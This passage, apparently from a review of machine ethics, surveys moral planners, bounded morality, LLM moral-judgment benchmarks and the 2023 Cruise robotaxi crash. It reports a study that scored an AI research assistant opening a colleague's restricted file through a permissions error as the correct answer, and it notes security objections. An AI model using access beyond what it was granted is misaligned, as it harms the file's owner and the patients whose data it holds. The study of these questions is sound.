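Kolker and colleagues compare only stealing at once with waiting both hours, but the middle row follows from the same rules. When the duty is in force, every history of the middle row's policy is open to attack, either because Hal died in an hour when stealing would have given him better odds or because he went on to steal.

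Whenever there is a single utilitarian theory, as in the first column of scores, the policy with the highest expected value faces no attacks, and every policy with a lower expected value faces at least one. Hypothetical retrospection therefore always gives the same answer as maximising expected value, though it also explains the decision with arguments. The decision can differ only when a second theory is added.

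The second theory creates a problem with severity, because the critical questions establish only which history was worse, not by how much. Scoring a death at −10,000 instead of −10 leaves the policies in the same order, and the program still recommends that Hal wait, with the same scores of 0.84 and 1.0. In effect, a certain theft outweighs an 84 per cent chance of a death that Hal had a good chance of avoiding. Stakeholders who ranked the two theories equally because they were unsure which to choose may not have realised that they were approving this trade-off.

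They can avoid it by ranking utility above the duty, which blocks the attacks on stealing and brings its score back to 0. But then the duty matters only when the policies have equal expected value, so any theft becomes acceptable if it slightly improves the chance of survival.

A smaller difficulty is how the program counts attacks. The 0.84 and 1.0 come from the paper's diagram, which counts each attacked argument once, but the paper's formula multiplies each history's probability by the number of attacks on it. Three histories of waiting attack each history of stealing, so stealing scores 3.0 by the formula. If a modeller treated Hal's two ways of dying as one history, stealing would score 2.0 in the same situation. Hal waits either way, but when the scores are closer, the verdict could depend on how finely the modeller divided up the outcomes.

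### The planner's own test

For their experiment, Kolker and colleagues built a more detailed version of the case. The next supply of insulin is 200 minutes away, and Hal can act every 10 minutes. Without insulin, he has a 0.6 probability of dying at each step. If he sets out for Carla's house, there is a 0.2 chance that he is caught, arrested and forced to wait. Once inside, he can search, leave money or go home. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step without her insulin. The theories measure Hal's and Carla's welfare separately.

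When the researchers ranked the two equally, the planner chose to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. They attributed the remaining non-acceptability to the chance that Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway. When they ranked Carla's welfare first, Hal had to stay at home, because no risk to her was permissible. They then restored the equal ranking and added an absolute rule against stealing. The planner still chose to steal, and the non-acceptability rose to 0.237.

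The same duty, at the same rank, reverses the decision in the small version of the case but not in the large one. This is probably because waiting is almost hopeless in the large version. Hal's chance of surviving 20 steps at these odds is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million, compared with 16 per cent in the two-hour version. He can also die or be arrested before he steals anything, so a plan to steal is no longer certain to break the rule.

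In another run, a theory that permitted stealing with compensation led Hal to leave the larger sum of money, and the score was 0.147. Kolker and colleagues interpret this as a partial recovery from 0.237. However, they also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's in that run, so the compensation may not explain the whole difference.

The runs took between 43.6 and 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. An online version of the paper by Kolker and colleagues gives 52.1 to 77.0 milliseconds, with the same decisions. These times are for a small problem, with only 286 combinations of state and time. The planner uses estimates to skip unpromising combinations, but it still examined 243 of them when it used only moral theories, and 271 when it also had a limit on cost. The researchers expect time and memory to grow exponentially on larger problems, because the number of possible histories can grow exponentially.

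Kolker and colleagues also deal with tasks that have an ordinary goal. Their planner acts as ethically as it can within a limit on cost, whereas Nashed and colleagues' ethically compliant system does the task as well as it can within a moral limit. Kolker and colleagues' planner also uses cost to choose between equally acceptable policies. They point out that without the cost limit, an ethical program for managing a company's investments might give to charity until the company was bankrupt.

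### What the planners take as given

Both designs address severity, one with a tolerance and the other with a ranking of theories. Both reduce the computation needed during operation by keeping the problem small or solving it in advance. Neither addresses model inaccuracy, because both rely on transition probabilities that someone has to supply before planning starts.

Hal's decision depends most on the 0.6, the assumed probability of dying in each hour. With utility alone, waiting both hours scores −10 × (1 − (1 − p)²), where p is that probability. This equals the −5 for stealing when p is about 0.29. If the true probability is lower, Hal should stay at home, but a planner that uses 0.6 will reason correctly from the wrong number and send him into Carla's house.

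Nashed and colleagues' merging experiment provides more direct evidence. In one test they replaced the car's model of how its moves affect other drivers with an uninformative one, in which every effect was equally likely whatever the car did. Under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, the car then never gave way, at any tolerance. The policy still satisfied the principle, because no action appeared to hurt anyone more than another and so the principle ruled none out. When they removed the information about where the other drivers were likely to be, the Golden Rule yielded no policy until the tolerance reached 60. Such a system is therefore guaranteed to comply with its principle only in the situation as its model represents it.

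A model can be inaccurate because it omits something, not only because it contains a wrong number. Nashed and colleagues describe a meal planner that optimises nutrition but leaves out allergies, religious rules, cost and whether there are children to feed. It finds the best solution to the problem as its designers specified it. Nashed and colleagues argue that such omissions are harder to deal with than approximations in an algorithm, because mathematicians understand the flaws of those approximations, whereas designers rarely report or justify what they have left out of a model.

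A system can also learn its probabilities. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adapts the idea of a moral constraint to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The agent uses what it has learned about risk to filter out actions that are likely to lead to a violation. No one has to supply the probabilities, but the agent's experience limits how reliable the constraint is.

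### Practical challenges from within the field

Dennis, who co-wrote both papers on hypothetical retrospection, and Fisher had already set out in 2018 what makes ethical reasoning hard to implement, apart from disagreements between moral theories. They argued that it has to balance several objectives, draw on very different kinds of evidence, often work in real time, propose actions as well as veto them, explain its decisions, and be open to verification. The two planners do best on balancing objectives and on explanation.

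Dennis and Fisher found that researchers had mostly avoided the problem of how a system interprets its situation. The case studies for the systems they surveyed used very simple methods or had an outside source supply the facts in the right form. The earliest system was Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which vetoed any attack that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Arkin's team acknowledged that their work assumed accurate identification of targets despite the fog of war, and they gave the program that information as part of each scenario. A single good method of interpretation wouldn't be enough either, because a simulation that can predict a collision can't establish whether a robot's help is eroding a patient's autonomy.

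A system operating in real time can consider only a limited number of options. Researchers in Bristol built robots that simulated the results of their possible actions, including the danger to people nearby. The first version tested every action on a grid, but a later version, on more complex robots, had time to test only a sample. The robot's ordinary control software selected that sample, which settled part of the ethical decision before the simulation ran.

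Even a planner with unlimited time can't choose an action that its designers left out. In the two-hour version of the Lost Insulin case, Hal can wait or steal, and no ranking of moral theories will lead him to call an ambulance. Dennis and Fisher would like ethical software to ask for more options when its existing ones are poor, and to find out what people want before it interferes. For example, a robot helping a smoker at home might check that he knows the risks and then let him smoke.

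The case for explicit planning is strongest on verification, but even simple rules become numerous. One small case study, for a system that learned its principles from ethicists, divided the possible situations into 13 regions, each with a different combination of ethical features. Programmers can make mistakes in coding such rules, and even correctly coded rules may not express what people value.

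Dennis and Fisher propose splitting the software in two. Several specialised modules would each assess one aspect of the situation, such as safety or privacy, and an "ethical arbiter" would apply the rules to their findings. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from the accuracy of the modules. They say this design doesn't solve any of the challenges but makes each one easier to work on. In the case of the stopped robotaxi, even an arbiter proven correct would follow its rules and pull over if a module wrongly reported that nobody was under the car.

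## The view that a limited agent should approximate or learn

An explicit planner works only after someone has reduced the problem to a size it can handle, which is hard to do for problems in a hospital or on a motorway. A third group of researchers starts from this limit and argues that no finite agent works out the ideal answer to a hard moral problem, so a decision should be judged by how well it approximates that answer, given the agent's time, information and computing power.

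People are also limited agents. Kanwal and colleagues cite experiments in which adults under mental load judged acts more by their outcomes and less by the intentions behind them, much as young children do. Because all doctors tire, hospitals limit shifts and write checklists.

### Breadth, depth and regret

The economist Herbert Simon called the idea that limits on computation shape how people decide "bounded rationality". Kanwal and colleagues extend it to ethics in a framework they call Bounded Morality. They represent a moral situation as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is someone or something whose welfare counts, and an edge joins two nodes if one can directly affect the other. An action changes the state of some nodes, and the effects spread along the edges one step at a time. The value of the action is the total welfare over all future steps, with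 later steps counting for less.

An agent with limited resources can simplify this picture in two ways. It can merge nodes into groups, and the number of nodes plus edges that remain is the breadth of its model. It can also look ahead only a certain number of steps, and that number is the model's depth. Breadth and depth both require computation, and the total available is fixed.

The price of simplifying is moral regret:

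regret = value of the best action − value of the action chosen,

with both values taken from the full graph over an unlimited future. In the example of the platform that sanctioned its users, the planner that looked only two steps ahead had a regret of about 0.32. Kanwal and colleagues compare strategies by their average regret over the situations an agent is likely to meet. Moral progress, as they define it, means lowering that average on the same budget.

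Consider ten people, each of whom can affect all the others. There are 10 nodes and 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 edges, so the breadth is 55. If the agent merges them into two groups of five with one link between the groups, the breadth falls to 2 + 1 = 3. (A strict reading of the definition also counts a link from each group to itself, which makes 5.)

Grouping simplifies the problem considerably but loses a lot of detail. The 20 links inside the groups disappear, and the 25 links between them become one. The agent must also treat everyone in a group alike. If it is deciding who should receive a drug, grouping cuts its options from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to four. If one woman in the first group is allergic, the agent can no longer withhold the drug from her without also withholding it from the other four.

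A better grouping can avoid this. In the platform example, putting the two extremists in one group and the two moderates in another, with the connector kept separate, left the best action available. The agent loses nothing by merging people who should get the same treatment, although identifying them may take a lot of computation.

What the agent gains from a smaller breadth is depth. Kanwal and colleagues assume that

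cost = αb + βbHᵖ,

where b is breadth, H is depth, and α, β and p are constants. Suppose α and β are 1, p is 2 and the budget is 550. With all ten people in the model, the agent can look 3 steps ahead, because 55 + 55 × 3² = 550. With two groups and a breadth of 3, it can look 13 steps ahead.

### What the framework proves

Kanwal and colleagues prove that storing a model requires resources at least proportional to its breadth, and that simulating one course of events requires resources at least proportional to breadth times depth. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. They also prove that the greatest feasible depth falls as breadth rises, but only under the formula for resource use above, which they chose because it is easy to work with. The formula leaves out the worst case, in which the number of plans to compare grows exponentially with depth.

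More broadly, Kanwal and colleagues suggest that moral theories are different ways of using limited computation. A utilitarian uses it to count as many people as possible. A contractualist, who asks whether anyone affected has a strong objection, considers few people but follows the consequences for them a long way ahead. Duties save computation by ruling out options before the search begins. An agent following virtue ethics looks no steps ahead and relies on dispositions it has already learned. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, and they did not test them on people or machines. Many philosophers would reject them outright. Kantians, for example, do not think the duty to keep a promise is a way of estimating welfare with less computation.

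Two assumptions limit the framework's use in critical domains. First, it assumes that the agent already knows how effects spread and how much each person's welfare counts. Regret therefore measures only the damage from limited computation, not from errors such as a car mistaking a pedestrian for a traffic cone. Second, calculating regret requires knowing the ideal answer, which is feasible for five imaginary users but not for a city's traffic. A developer could still get at least a rough estimate of regret by running two strategies, one using much more computation than the other, on a sample of cases and checking how often they disagree.

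### Choosing between a rule and a negotiation

An agent that must approximate also has to decide how carefully to think about each case. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide. Its ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could negotiate freely, with full information and unlimited time. Real negotiations are slow and often impossible, so the agent can simulate one or follow a rule that stands in for the result of an earlier negotiation.

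One example is a town that bans noise after 10 pm. The ban usually approximates what the neighbours would agree to. But if every neighbour has been invited to a New Year's Eve party and consents to the noise, it does not, and an agent that understands why the rule exists can allow an exception.

To score an agreement, Levine and colleagues multiply together each person's gain compared with having no agreement. If two neighbours gain 4 each, the score is 16. If one gains 9 and the other gains nothing, the score is 0, even though the total gain is higher. The agent then picks the method of thinking with the highest expected value of

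product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method.

Suppose a rule leads to an agreement worth 10 and uses computation worth 1, while a simulated negotiation leads to an agreement worth 16 but uses computation worth 8. The rule is better, with a net value of 9 compared with 8. If the agreements were worth ten times as much and the computation stayed the same, the negotiation would be better, with a net value of 152 compared with 99.

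Nobody has yet worked out these costs for a real system, so Levine and colleagues replaced the formula with a written instruction in their experiment. The model was to follow a rule if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. They compared this with three other prompts: one requesting only a verdict, one requiring rules, and one requiring negotiation.

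Four language models received all four prompts, with 240 short cases about AI agents. In one of the 120 hard cases, an AI research assistant needs a figure from a colleague's restricted file to win a $1 million grant. The colleague is unreachable, and a permissions error has left the file readable. In the easy version, the file contains patients' confidential genetic data, and opening it would save about 15 minutes.

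The models were nearly perfect on the easy cases with every prompt. On the hard cases they did badly when they had to follow rules, and nearly perfectly when they simulated a negotiation, though this took the most text. Letting the model choose its method produced intermediate accuracy and length.

These results show that a prompt can make a model reason more about some cases than others. They are weaker evidence that the answers were right, because Levine and colleagues set the correct answers by the standard of mutual benefit, which the negotiation prompt instructed the models to maximise. In every hard case, they counted breaking the rule as correct, but many security officers would say that the research assistant, for example, should leave the restricted file alone.

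The instruction also requires the model to judge the stakes before it has thought carefully about the case, so a poor sense of severity would lead it to choose the wrong method. It doesn't account for how much time is left either, though the formula could penalize delay. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify is in an unusual, high-stakes situation, so the instruction would have it use the slowest method when it has the least time.

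### Learning to decide in advance

An agent without time to deliberate can rely on a network trained beforehand. For ethical decisions, the training signal usually comes from people's judgements. Delphi, one of the best-known systems of this kind, learned from 1.75 million such judgements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, and many people find Delphi's answers intuitive.

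General-purpose language models learn from vast amounts of text and then from people's ratings of their answers. Zhu and Lazar (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this training was enough to produce at least some kind of moral reasoning, although many had expected that programmers would have to write a moral theory into the software.

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, applied the same approach to driving. Their program takes over from a car's ordinary software only when braking cannot prevent a collision. It receives 40 numbers describing the situation, including how many pedestrians are in each possible path, and chooses to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They tested it on written-out, single-step situations, not in a driving simulator.

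The training signal came from two people at a college who had never studied ethics. They looked at pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. From their answers, a second network learned to give each action a score R, such that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

The probability is 50 per cent if A and B have equal scores, 73 per cent if A leads by 1 point, and 88 per cent if A leads by 2. The driving program then learned by trial and error to choose actions that earned a high reward. The learned score made up 70 per cent of the reward, and fixed safety terms made up the rest.

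Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 crash scenarios, trained the program on 160 and tested it on the other 40. They scored its choices against a codebook that defined the correct utilitarian action as the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. The program chose correctly in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When they removed the human ratings and trained it on a hand-designed reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They attribute the difference to the raters, who preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to steering the harm towards someone else. They conclude that the program learned ethics as people practise it.

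The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. As Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, two raters cannot represent people in general. The program also sometimes swerved right but never left, although swerving left was the correct action in 100 of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction would not obviously explain why it swerved in only one direction. Mbrice and colleagues' own training curves suggest a more ordinary failure, in which the scoring network fitted itself to noise in the ratings. The two accuracy figures may not be comparable either, because 90.3 per cent was a peak during training, and no whole number of scenarios out of 40 gives that percentage.

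Even the better result does little to support using learning for this task. The program received the number of pedestrians in each path, so a few lines of ordinary code could have picked the path with the fewest and matched the codebook almost every time. Learning is most useful when nobody can write down the right answer, but the codebook already specified it here.

### How well language models judge

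Language models face a harder task, because people ask them about situations that no codebook covers. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. To keep the models from relying on memorised votes, they reworded each post and kept only the 7.2 per cent that a model never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 each.

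They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements of it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models, which were OpenAI's, and 0.22 for a panel of all the models. A gap of 0.25 means, for example, that 60 per cent of people found an action acceptable but the model did so 85 or 35 per cent of the time.

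The models agreed well with people where people agreed with one another. Where people were evenly split, the gap between the models' judgements and people's rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models, which often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". The models also drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. Prompting the models with the values that people tend to raise on each topic improved their agreement with human judgements by 64.3 per cent.

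The models were from 2024 and 2025, and forum users are not a random sample of humanity. A system that has to act must choose something, so a firm verdict on a divisive question is not necessarily a mistake. But a doctor or lender who sees the model give the same answer every time may wrongly conclude that the question is settled.

Other studies have found a similar loss of gradation. The Moral Machine was an online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger language models match the average preferences in that survey but exaggerate them until they are almost all-or-nothing. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used 251,334 crowd-sourced judgements to measure how typical an action is of moral categories such as harm or betrayal, and found that language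 models preserve these human categories only weakly.

Counting verdicts cannot show whether a model is right about questions on which people disagree. Moor recommended examining the reasons in those cases. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, does this with 1,000 dilemmas, 500 of them public. For each dilemma, philosophers listed 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover, and a language model checks whether an answer covers them. Zhu and Lazar rescored thirteen models' answers to the public dilemmas and found an average of 70.9 out of 100.

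Zhu and Lazar think the checklists partly explain the low scores. They asked models to write their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, and the checklists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points. They found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' points were too specific by MoReBench's own standard, for example by demanding a particular line of argument. After they had those points rewritten in more general terms, the average score rose to 89.3.

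Scores can be expected to rise when the requirements become more general. Language models also chose which points to rewrite, rewrote them and graded the answers, and two of the rewriting models were among those tested. The checklist test may also be too easy. Mistral 7B, a much smaller and older model, covered 85.7 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored only 54.1 for its written analyses of the same dilemmas.

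There is fairly good evidence that models can name the considerations that matter in a written dilemma, but less evidence that they can weigh them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that checklists cannot establish whether the final recommendation follows from the reasoning, and no human experts wrote analyses for comparison. Models' answers can also depend on factors that should not affect, for example, a loan applicant's chances. Zhu and Lazar report that, in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), incidental emotional context shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

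### Copied errors and unforeseen cases

The main objection to training a system on people's judgements is that it can learn their mistakes and can fail on cases unlike those in its training. Kanwal and colleagues accept that it can learn the mistakes. If human judgements are approximations made by limited minds, a machine that copies them will also copy their limits, even if it has far more computing power. The researchers would rather build systems whose moral reasoning improves as their resources grow.

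Failures on unfamiliar cases may also be hard to notice. When Nashed and colleagues' planner could not satisfy the Golden Rule, it returned nothing, so the engineers knew there was a problem. Mbrice and colleagues' program, however, always picks the highest-ranked of its three actions, even when the situation barely resembles the 160 it was trained on.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, add that learning from many people's preferences still requires weighing moral considerations against one another, but makes the weighing less visible. Their example is a moderation program deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. An explicit program would have to weigh the child's dignity against the historical record, while a learned one takes its answer from people's preferences.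 Someone still has to decide whom to ask and how to combine their answers.

That choice can determine the outcome. Suppose six of ten raters slightly prefer removing the photograph (strength 1 each) and the other four strongly prefer keeping it (strength 3 each). The photograph is removed by six to four under a majority vote, but kept by 12 to 6 if the strengths are added up.

Defenders of learning reply that hand-written rules fail too, on cases their authors did not foresee. Mbrice and colleagues' codebook covered only crashes with three possible actions, yet the people who applied it disagreed about what some of the rules required, and the researchers had to revise it repeatedly. Models that had to follow familiar rules did badly on Levine and colleagues' hard cases by the researchers' standard, although the researchers had designed those cases so that the rules would give the wrong answer.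 A language model can at least offer a judgement on a case that no rule mentions.

A designer can combine a learned score with hand-written penalties. Mbrice and colleagues' program has an optional hand-written penalty of 100 points for swerving into a pedestrian, which they left switched off. The learned score ranges only from −3 to 3, so the penalty would outweigh anything the program had learned from the raters. It would also apply when the program swerved into one pedestrian to avoid hitting ten.

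## How accurate must the world model be?

Mbrice and colleagues gave their crash program the number of pedestrians in each path. A car on the road must work out that number from its cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Brundage doubts that machines can do such things reliably enough, while Tolmeijer and colleagues are more hopeful about narrow domains. Which of them is right depends on what kinds of error a system makes and how much accuracy the decision requires.

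A world model can be wrong in four ways. A perception error is a mistake about the present situation, and a prediction error is a mistake about what will happen next. An omission leaves out something morally relevant, so the decision may be wrong even if every number in the model is correct. For example, Nashed and colleagues' meal planner left out allergies. Finally, a system that relies on a model of people's moral judgements can be wrong about what they think is right.

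A test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 made both a perception error and a prediction error. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as something else, then as a bicycle, and did not place her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact (Lundgren, 2021, *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*). Investigators found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. Prediction can also fail when perception is sound. In April 2023 Cruise recalled software in 300 vehicles because it might wrongly predict the movement of buses and tractor trailers (*Ads software error may cause crash*, 2023).

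### Why severity raises the accuracy required

The comparison that the stopped robotaxi had to make follows a general rule. If stopping costs c, and carrying on would cause a harm H with probability p, the system should stop when

p > c/H.

For the robotaxi, this gives the same threshold as before, one in a thousand, or 0.1 per cent. The formula applies when stopping prevents all of the harm. If stopping prevents only half of it, the threshold doubles to 0.2 per cent.

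A threshold this low is hard to apply. Most people would call a danger of 0.05 per cent and a danger of 0.5 per cent equally remote, but the car should move in the first case and stay put in the second. A detector that sounds excellent may not be able to tell them apart. Suppose that one in ten collisions with pedestrians leaves someone under the car, and that a detector correctly reports whether anyone is there 99 per cent of the time. When it reports that nobody is there, the probability that it is wrong is

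(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.11 per cent.

That is still above the threshold, so the car should not move even after a 99 per cent accurate detector has indicated that it can.

Showing that a danger is below the threshold also takes many trials. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without the event to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is rarer than 0.1 per cent, by the same calculation that gave 30,000 clean trials for a limit of one grave error in 10,000. If the event happens once during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 trials.

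For small thresholds, the number of clean trials needed is roughly 3 × H/c, so the required evidence grows in proportion to severity. A rate measured across all collisions also doesn't establish the danger in the few that knock someone under the bumper.

Because errors differ in severity, counting them is also a poor way to measure a medical system. Suppose two triage programs each advise 1,000 patients. The first sends 50 healthy people to hospital. The second makes only two mistakes, sending one healthy person to hospital and telling one person with a heart attack to stay at home. The second program is 99.8 per cent accurate and the first 95 per cent, but if a needless visit does 1 unit of harm and a missed heart attack does 1,000, the second program does 1,001 units of harm and the first does only 50. We also cannot tell from MYCIN's 75 per cent approval rate whether its other recommendations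 were slightly inferior or dangerous. A test that graded each error by the harm it could do, and counted missing advice along with bad advice, would distinguish the two.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

The Cruise crash is a well-documented case of a machine harming someone because its world model was wrong. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an attached technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

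At about 9.29 pm, a Nissan with a human driver and an empty Cruise robotaxi were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco, the Nissan in the inner lane and the robotaxi in the kerb lane. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman walked onto it against the pedestrian signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane, and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the robotaxi's lane, and fled.

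The robotaxi had been tracking her for half a minute. It more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because it correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman still criticises the acceleration, because California law requires drivers to take due care near a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a faster car has less time to deal with surprises. The table shows what happened next, timed from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

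| Seconds | Event | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one | Prediction |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the robotaxi's camera | |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her, and from then on detects her only intermittently | Perception |
| −0.78 | She lands about 21 feet in front of the robotaxi, which is doing 18.4 mph and speeds up slightly | Perception, with a slow response |
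| −0.25 | The robotaxi brakes and steers, because something is occupying the road ahead | |
| 0 | It hits her with its front bumper at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact | Perception |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath | |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Perception and omission |
| 5.8 | It registers that one wheel is turning differently from the others, and begins to stop | |
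| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph | |

The investigators and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which is when she landed in its lane. A human needs between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds to react even to an expected hazard, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that a computer had enough time if it responded immediately, and that even a later response might have reduced her injuries. But an immediate response leaves no time for processing. His objection is stronger if the available time is measured from when the Nissan struck her a few feet away. The robotaxi then had 2.9 seconds, but its software did not treat the collision in the next lane as a warning.

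Nobody defends the robotaxi for driving on after it stopped. Exponent found that an alert human driver would have known that something had been hit and would not have continued without investigating.

According to Exponent, the root cause was the software's mistaken report of a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by moving to the outermost lane, and to more serious ones with an emergency stop. It misidentified the impact because its record of the woman's position was wrong. Koopman adds that the car's own body largely hid her from the lidar at that range. The software also failed to classify her consistently, but this did not affect the pullover because it treated every non-vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing its response. The designers had allowed for uncertainty about what the car hit, but not about the object's location.

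The map was wrong as well. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. Exponent's account suggests that the car would not have moved if either the impact report or the map had been right. A mislabelled lane affects every car that uses the street, so a wrong impact report is enough to cause the same failure there. If impact reports are wrong in one collision in 100, the risk on that street is also one in 100. It would be one in 10,000 if map errors were equally rare and occurred independently in each collision.

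Koopman also describes the software's failure to account for the obvious possibility that the woman was still close by, even though it had just lost track of her after another car hit her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Correcting this failure requires no new sensor, only a rule that a person who disappears from view still exists. None of the published accounts identifies an error about what people judge to be right.

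Cruise recalled the collision software in November 2023. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), a letter from the American road-safety regulator, lists 950 affected units. Cruise had already sent an update to its supervised test cars and promised to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. In a statement carried by Autonomous Vehicle International, the company said the recall covered cases in which a car might pull out of traffic when it should stay where it was. Changing the response can be easier than perfecting the model, because a car that always stays still after hitting a person doesn't need to tell a side impact from a frontal one.

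These findings come from Cruise's investigation of itself. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published analysis is so heavily redacted that even the number of cameras on the car is hidden. Koopman assumes that the redacted passages would not contradict the visible ones, but recommends treating the published material as the most favourable picture Cruise could present. However, both reports concede the most damaging points, and Koopman reached his harsher conclusions from the same documents.

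### What a driving record can establish

By Cruise's count, the crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such injuries occur at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in about 900,000 miles to one in about 200 million.

The mileage is also weak evidence of how the car responds to a collision, because almost all of it was ordinary driving that did not involve the collision-response software. Millions of uneventful miles can build confidence in how a car keeps its lane but include almost no real tests of how it treats an injured pedestrian. Engineers can add tests on closed tracks and in simulators, but only for situations someone has thought of. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who described the sequence in this crash as an "insane hypothetical".

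More serious outcomes are rarer, so measuring how often they happen takes more driving. According to Cruise, more than 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so there is about one death for every 75 million miles. By the same arithmetic as before, a company would have to drive some 225 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than that average. It could show a low rate of dented bumpers in far fewer miles.

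The low rate of minor crashes may not carry over to deadly ones. It would if the same mistakes caused both, and both often do begin with late braking. But the dragging arose from a manoeuvre that the car performed only after a crash, so a record of minor collisions would have revealed the danger only if one of them had put somebody under the car. A regulator therefore needs to see the record broken down by severity and to know which parts of the software the cars used during the miles driven.

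### Choosing what the machine receives

The rule of stopping when p exceeds c/H belongs to what Lundgren calls the standard approach to uncertainty. In this approach, philosophers first decide what is right when all the facts are known, then use a theory of rational choice, such as maximising expected value, to deal with uncertainty. Lundgren argues that this postpones ethical questions that a designer cannot avoid. For example, how fast a car should go depends on how reliably it can recognise a pedestrian. How much unreliability is acceptable at a given speed is a moral question, because people may have a right not to be exposed to certain risks, or a claim to a fair distribution of them.

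A defender of the standard approach could reply that such concerns belong in c and H. If exposing someone to danger wrongs her even when nothing happens, the designer can count that as a harm. This reply works fairly well as long as the designer knows what to include. A better argument, from Lundgren, concerns facts the machine never receives.

Suppose that three factors, A, B and C, determine what is right in every situation, and that a machine applies the correct moral theory perfectly but can detect only A and B. It will treat two situations that differ only in C alike, even when they require different actions. It can also treat two situations differently because they differ in A and B, even when a difference in C offsets this and makes them morally equivalent. A better theory or a faster processor would not prevent these errors, because the machine still could not detect C.

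A realistic example is lending, where A is an applicant's income, B is her debts, and C is the reason her income fell last year. Someone who took six months off to nurse a dying parent can have the same income and debts as someone whose trade is disappearing. A lender that does not find out why their incomes fell will give them the same answer. Many of the people Bosri and colleagues surveyed complained about this sort of missing fact.

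The obvious remedy is to collect C, but Lundgren points out that collecting more data usually has drawbacks. His example is the much-discussed choice between hitting a child and hitting a grandmother, assuming for the sake of argument that being a grandmother matters. A car could guess from a camera image that someone is an old woman, but some old women have no grandchildren and some grandmothers are young. To identify grandmothers more accurately, it would need facial recognition and a database of family relationships. A city full of such cars would be a system of mass surveillance, and most of the people it watched would never have agreed to it or ridden in one of the cars.

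Restricting a system to harmless data does not fully solve the problem, because such data can reveal sensitive facts. Lundgren cites research that predicted people's politics and sexuality from their Facebook likes. Extra inputs tend to make a model larger and harder to explain, which matters to a patient who has to consent to a treatment or a defendant who wants to appeal. They also take time to process. If a car has half a second before a collision, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time after 0.2 seconds is better than one that is right 99 per cent of the time after 0.6 seconds.

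Lundgren proposes that designers start with the goal and then list the technical options that exist, because much of the literature on crashes assumes abilities that no car has. For each option, they should identify how much privacy and transparency it sacrifices and how much money it costs, decide how much certainty is worth those drawbacks, and consider how the option performs under time pressure. They should revisit earlier steps when a later one changes the assessment.

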